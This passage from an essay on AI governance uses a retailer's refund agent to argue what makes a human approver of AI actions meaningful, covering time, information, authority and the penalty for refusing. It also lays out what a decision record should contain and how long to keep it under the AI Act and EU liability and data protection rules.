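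Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency adopted it. A retailer doesn't need public approval for its refund agent, since its customers, unlike people applying for a benefit, can shop elsewhere. But it should still have evidence that its oversight works, because the share of harmful requests people stop depends so much on the screen and the setting. If the retailer's managers miss most planted errors in a trial, it should narrow what the agent can do instead of launching with those managers as the safeguard.

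### What makes a named approver fair

A good reply to both critics is that if nobody has to approve an action, responsibility may end up with no one, as it did in the teams of agents where each checked only its own module. With a named approver, a customer can ask for the reasons behind a decision, and someone inside the company has a motive to stop a doubtful payment. Removing the approver because oversight is imperfect could make the company even less accountable.

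The reply works only if the approver has enough time, the right information, real authority, and nothing to lose by refusing. A company can check each of these conditions.

If the retailer gives a manager all 200 daily refunds and two hours to review them, the manager has 36 seconds for each instead of three minutes. Whoever set that workload is then more to blame for a missed error than the manager is. To have enough information, the manager needs the order and the courier's record as well as the agent's summary. Authority means that the payment code blocks any refund the manager refuses, and that the manager can change the amount or ask for more evidence without first persuading a superior.

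The penalty for refusing is the easiest to overlook because it may not appear in any policy. If approving takes one click but refusing requires a written explanation and a call to the customer, the manager faces that penalty several times a day. A target for closing complaints quickly also penalizes refusal. The retailer could ask for a short reason for both approvals and refusals, assign the follow-up work to someone else, and not count reasonable refusals against the manager even when the refund turns out to have been correct.

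So the retailer should name more than one responsible person. The manager should answer for the decision on each refund, and the head of customer service for the approval threshold and the number of reviews per person. The engineer in charge of the program should answer for whether the screen shows the true state of the order. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, write that responsibility for an agent's risks is spread over developers, cloud providers and the organisations that deploy it. The retailer's contract should therefore name who at the supplier must respond when the fault lies in the model.

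### What a decision record should hold

The ICO's draft guide tells organisations to keep a record of how a person was involved in each decision. A log entry that says "approved" with a name and a time would satisfy few of the people who might later need it. Take the customer who received a replacement coat on Monday and for whom the agent proposed an $80 refund on Wednesday. A useful record of the manager's decision might look like this:

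| What to record | Example | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The rule in force | "Refund or replace, never both", version 12, approved by the head of customer service | Who set the limits |
| The source of the proposal | The customer's complaint, the model version and the version of its instructions | Whether a recent change caused the error |
| The exact action | $80 to the original card, with the order number and a hash of the call | What the manager was deciding on |
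| The evidence shown | The courier's record as it stood at 10:42, and Monday's replacement | What the manager could have known |
| Earlier checks | Price rule passed, model reviewer allowed | Which other checks missed the problem |
| The approver | Name, role and spending limit | Whether this person had the authority |
| The decision | Opened at 10:42, refused at 10:45, "replacement already sent" | Whether the person exercised judgement |
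| The workload | Request 14 of 38 that day | Whether the person had enough time |
| The result | No payment, customer informed at 11:00 | Whether the software carried out the decision |

The record needs a copy of the evidence, because a link to the courier's website may show something different by the time anyone investigates. Like the approval, the record has to be out of the agent's reach, and the approver shouldn't be able to edit it afterwards either. If the manager later corrects a mistake, the correction should go in a new entry.

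Even a complete record shows only that the evidence was on the screen, not that the manager read it. Patterns across many records are more informative. Valente suggests looking at how quickly people confirm requests and whether their approval rates vary between types of action. Someone who approves refunds, address changes and credit requests at the same speed and rate probably isn't distinguishing between them, although each approval looks proper by itself.

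Records of refusals are as useful as records of approvals. The retailer can use them to show a court or regulator that the approver was able to say no, and it needs them if it has to prove that its employee does more than repeat the agent's rating.

The retention period for these records has to balance possible legal claims against data protection. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Manufacturers have reason to keep records for years, because under the Product Liability Directive a victim generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A court can also order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to do so. But under data protection law, companies may keep data that identifies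 people only as long as they need it. The retailer could keep the rule, the exact action and the decision for as long as someone might bring a claim, and delete the customer's messages sooner unless there is a dispute.
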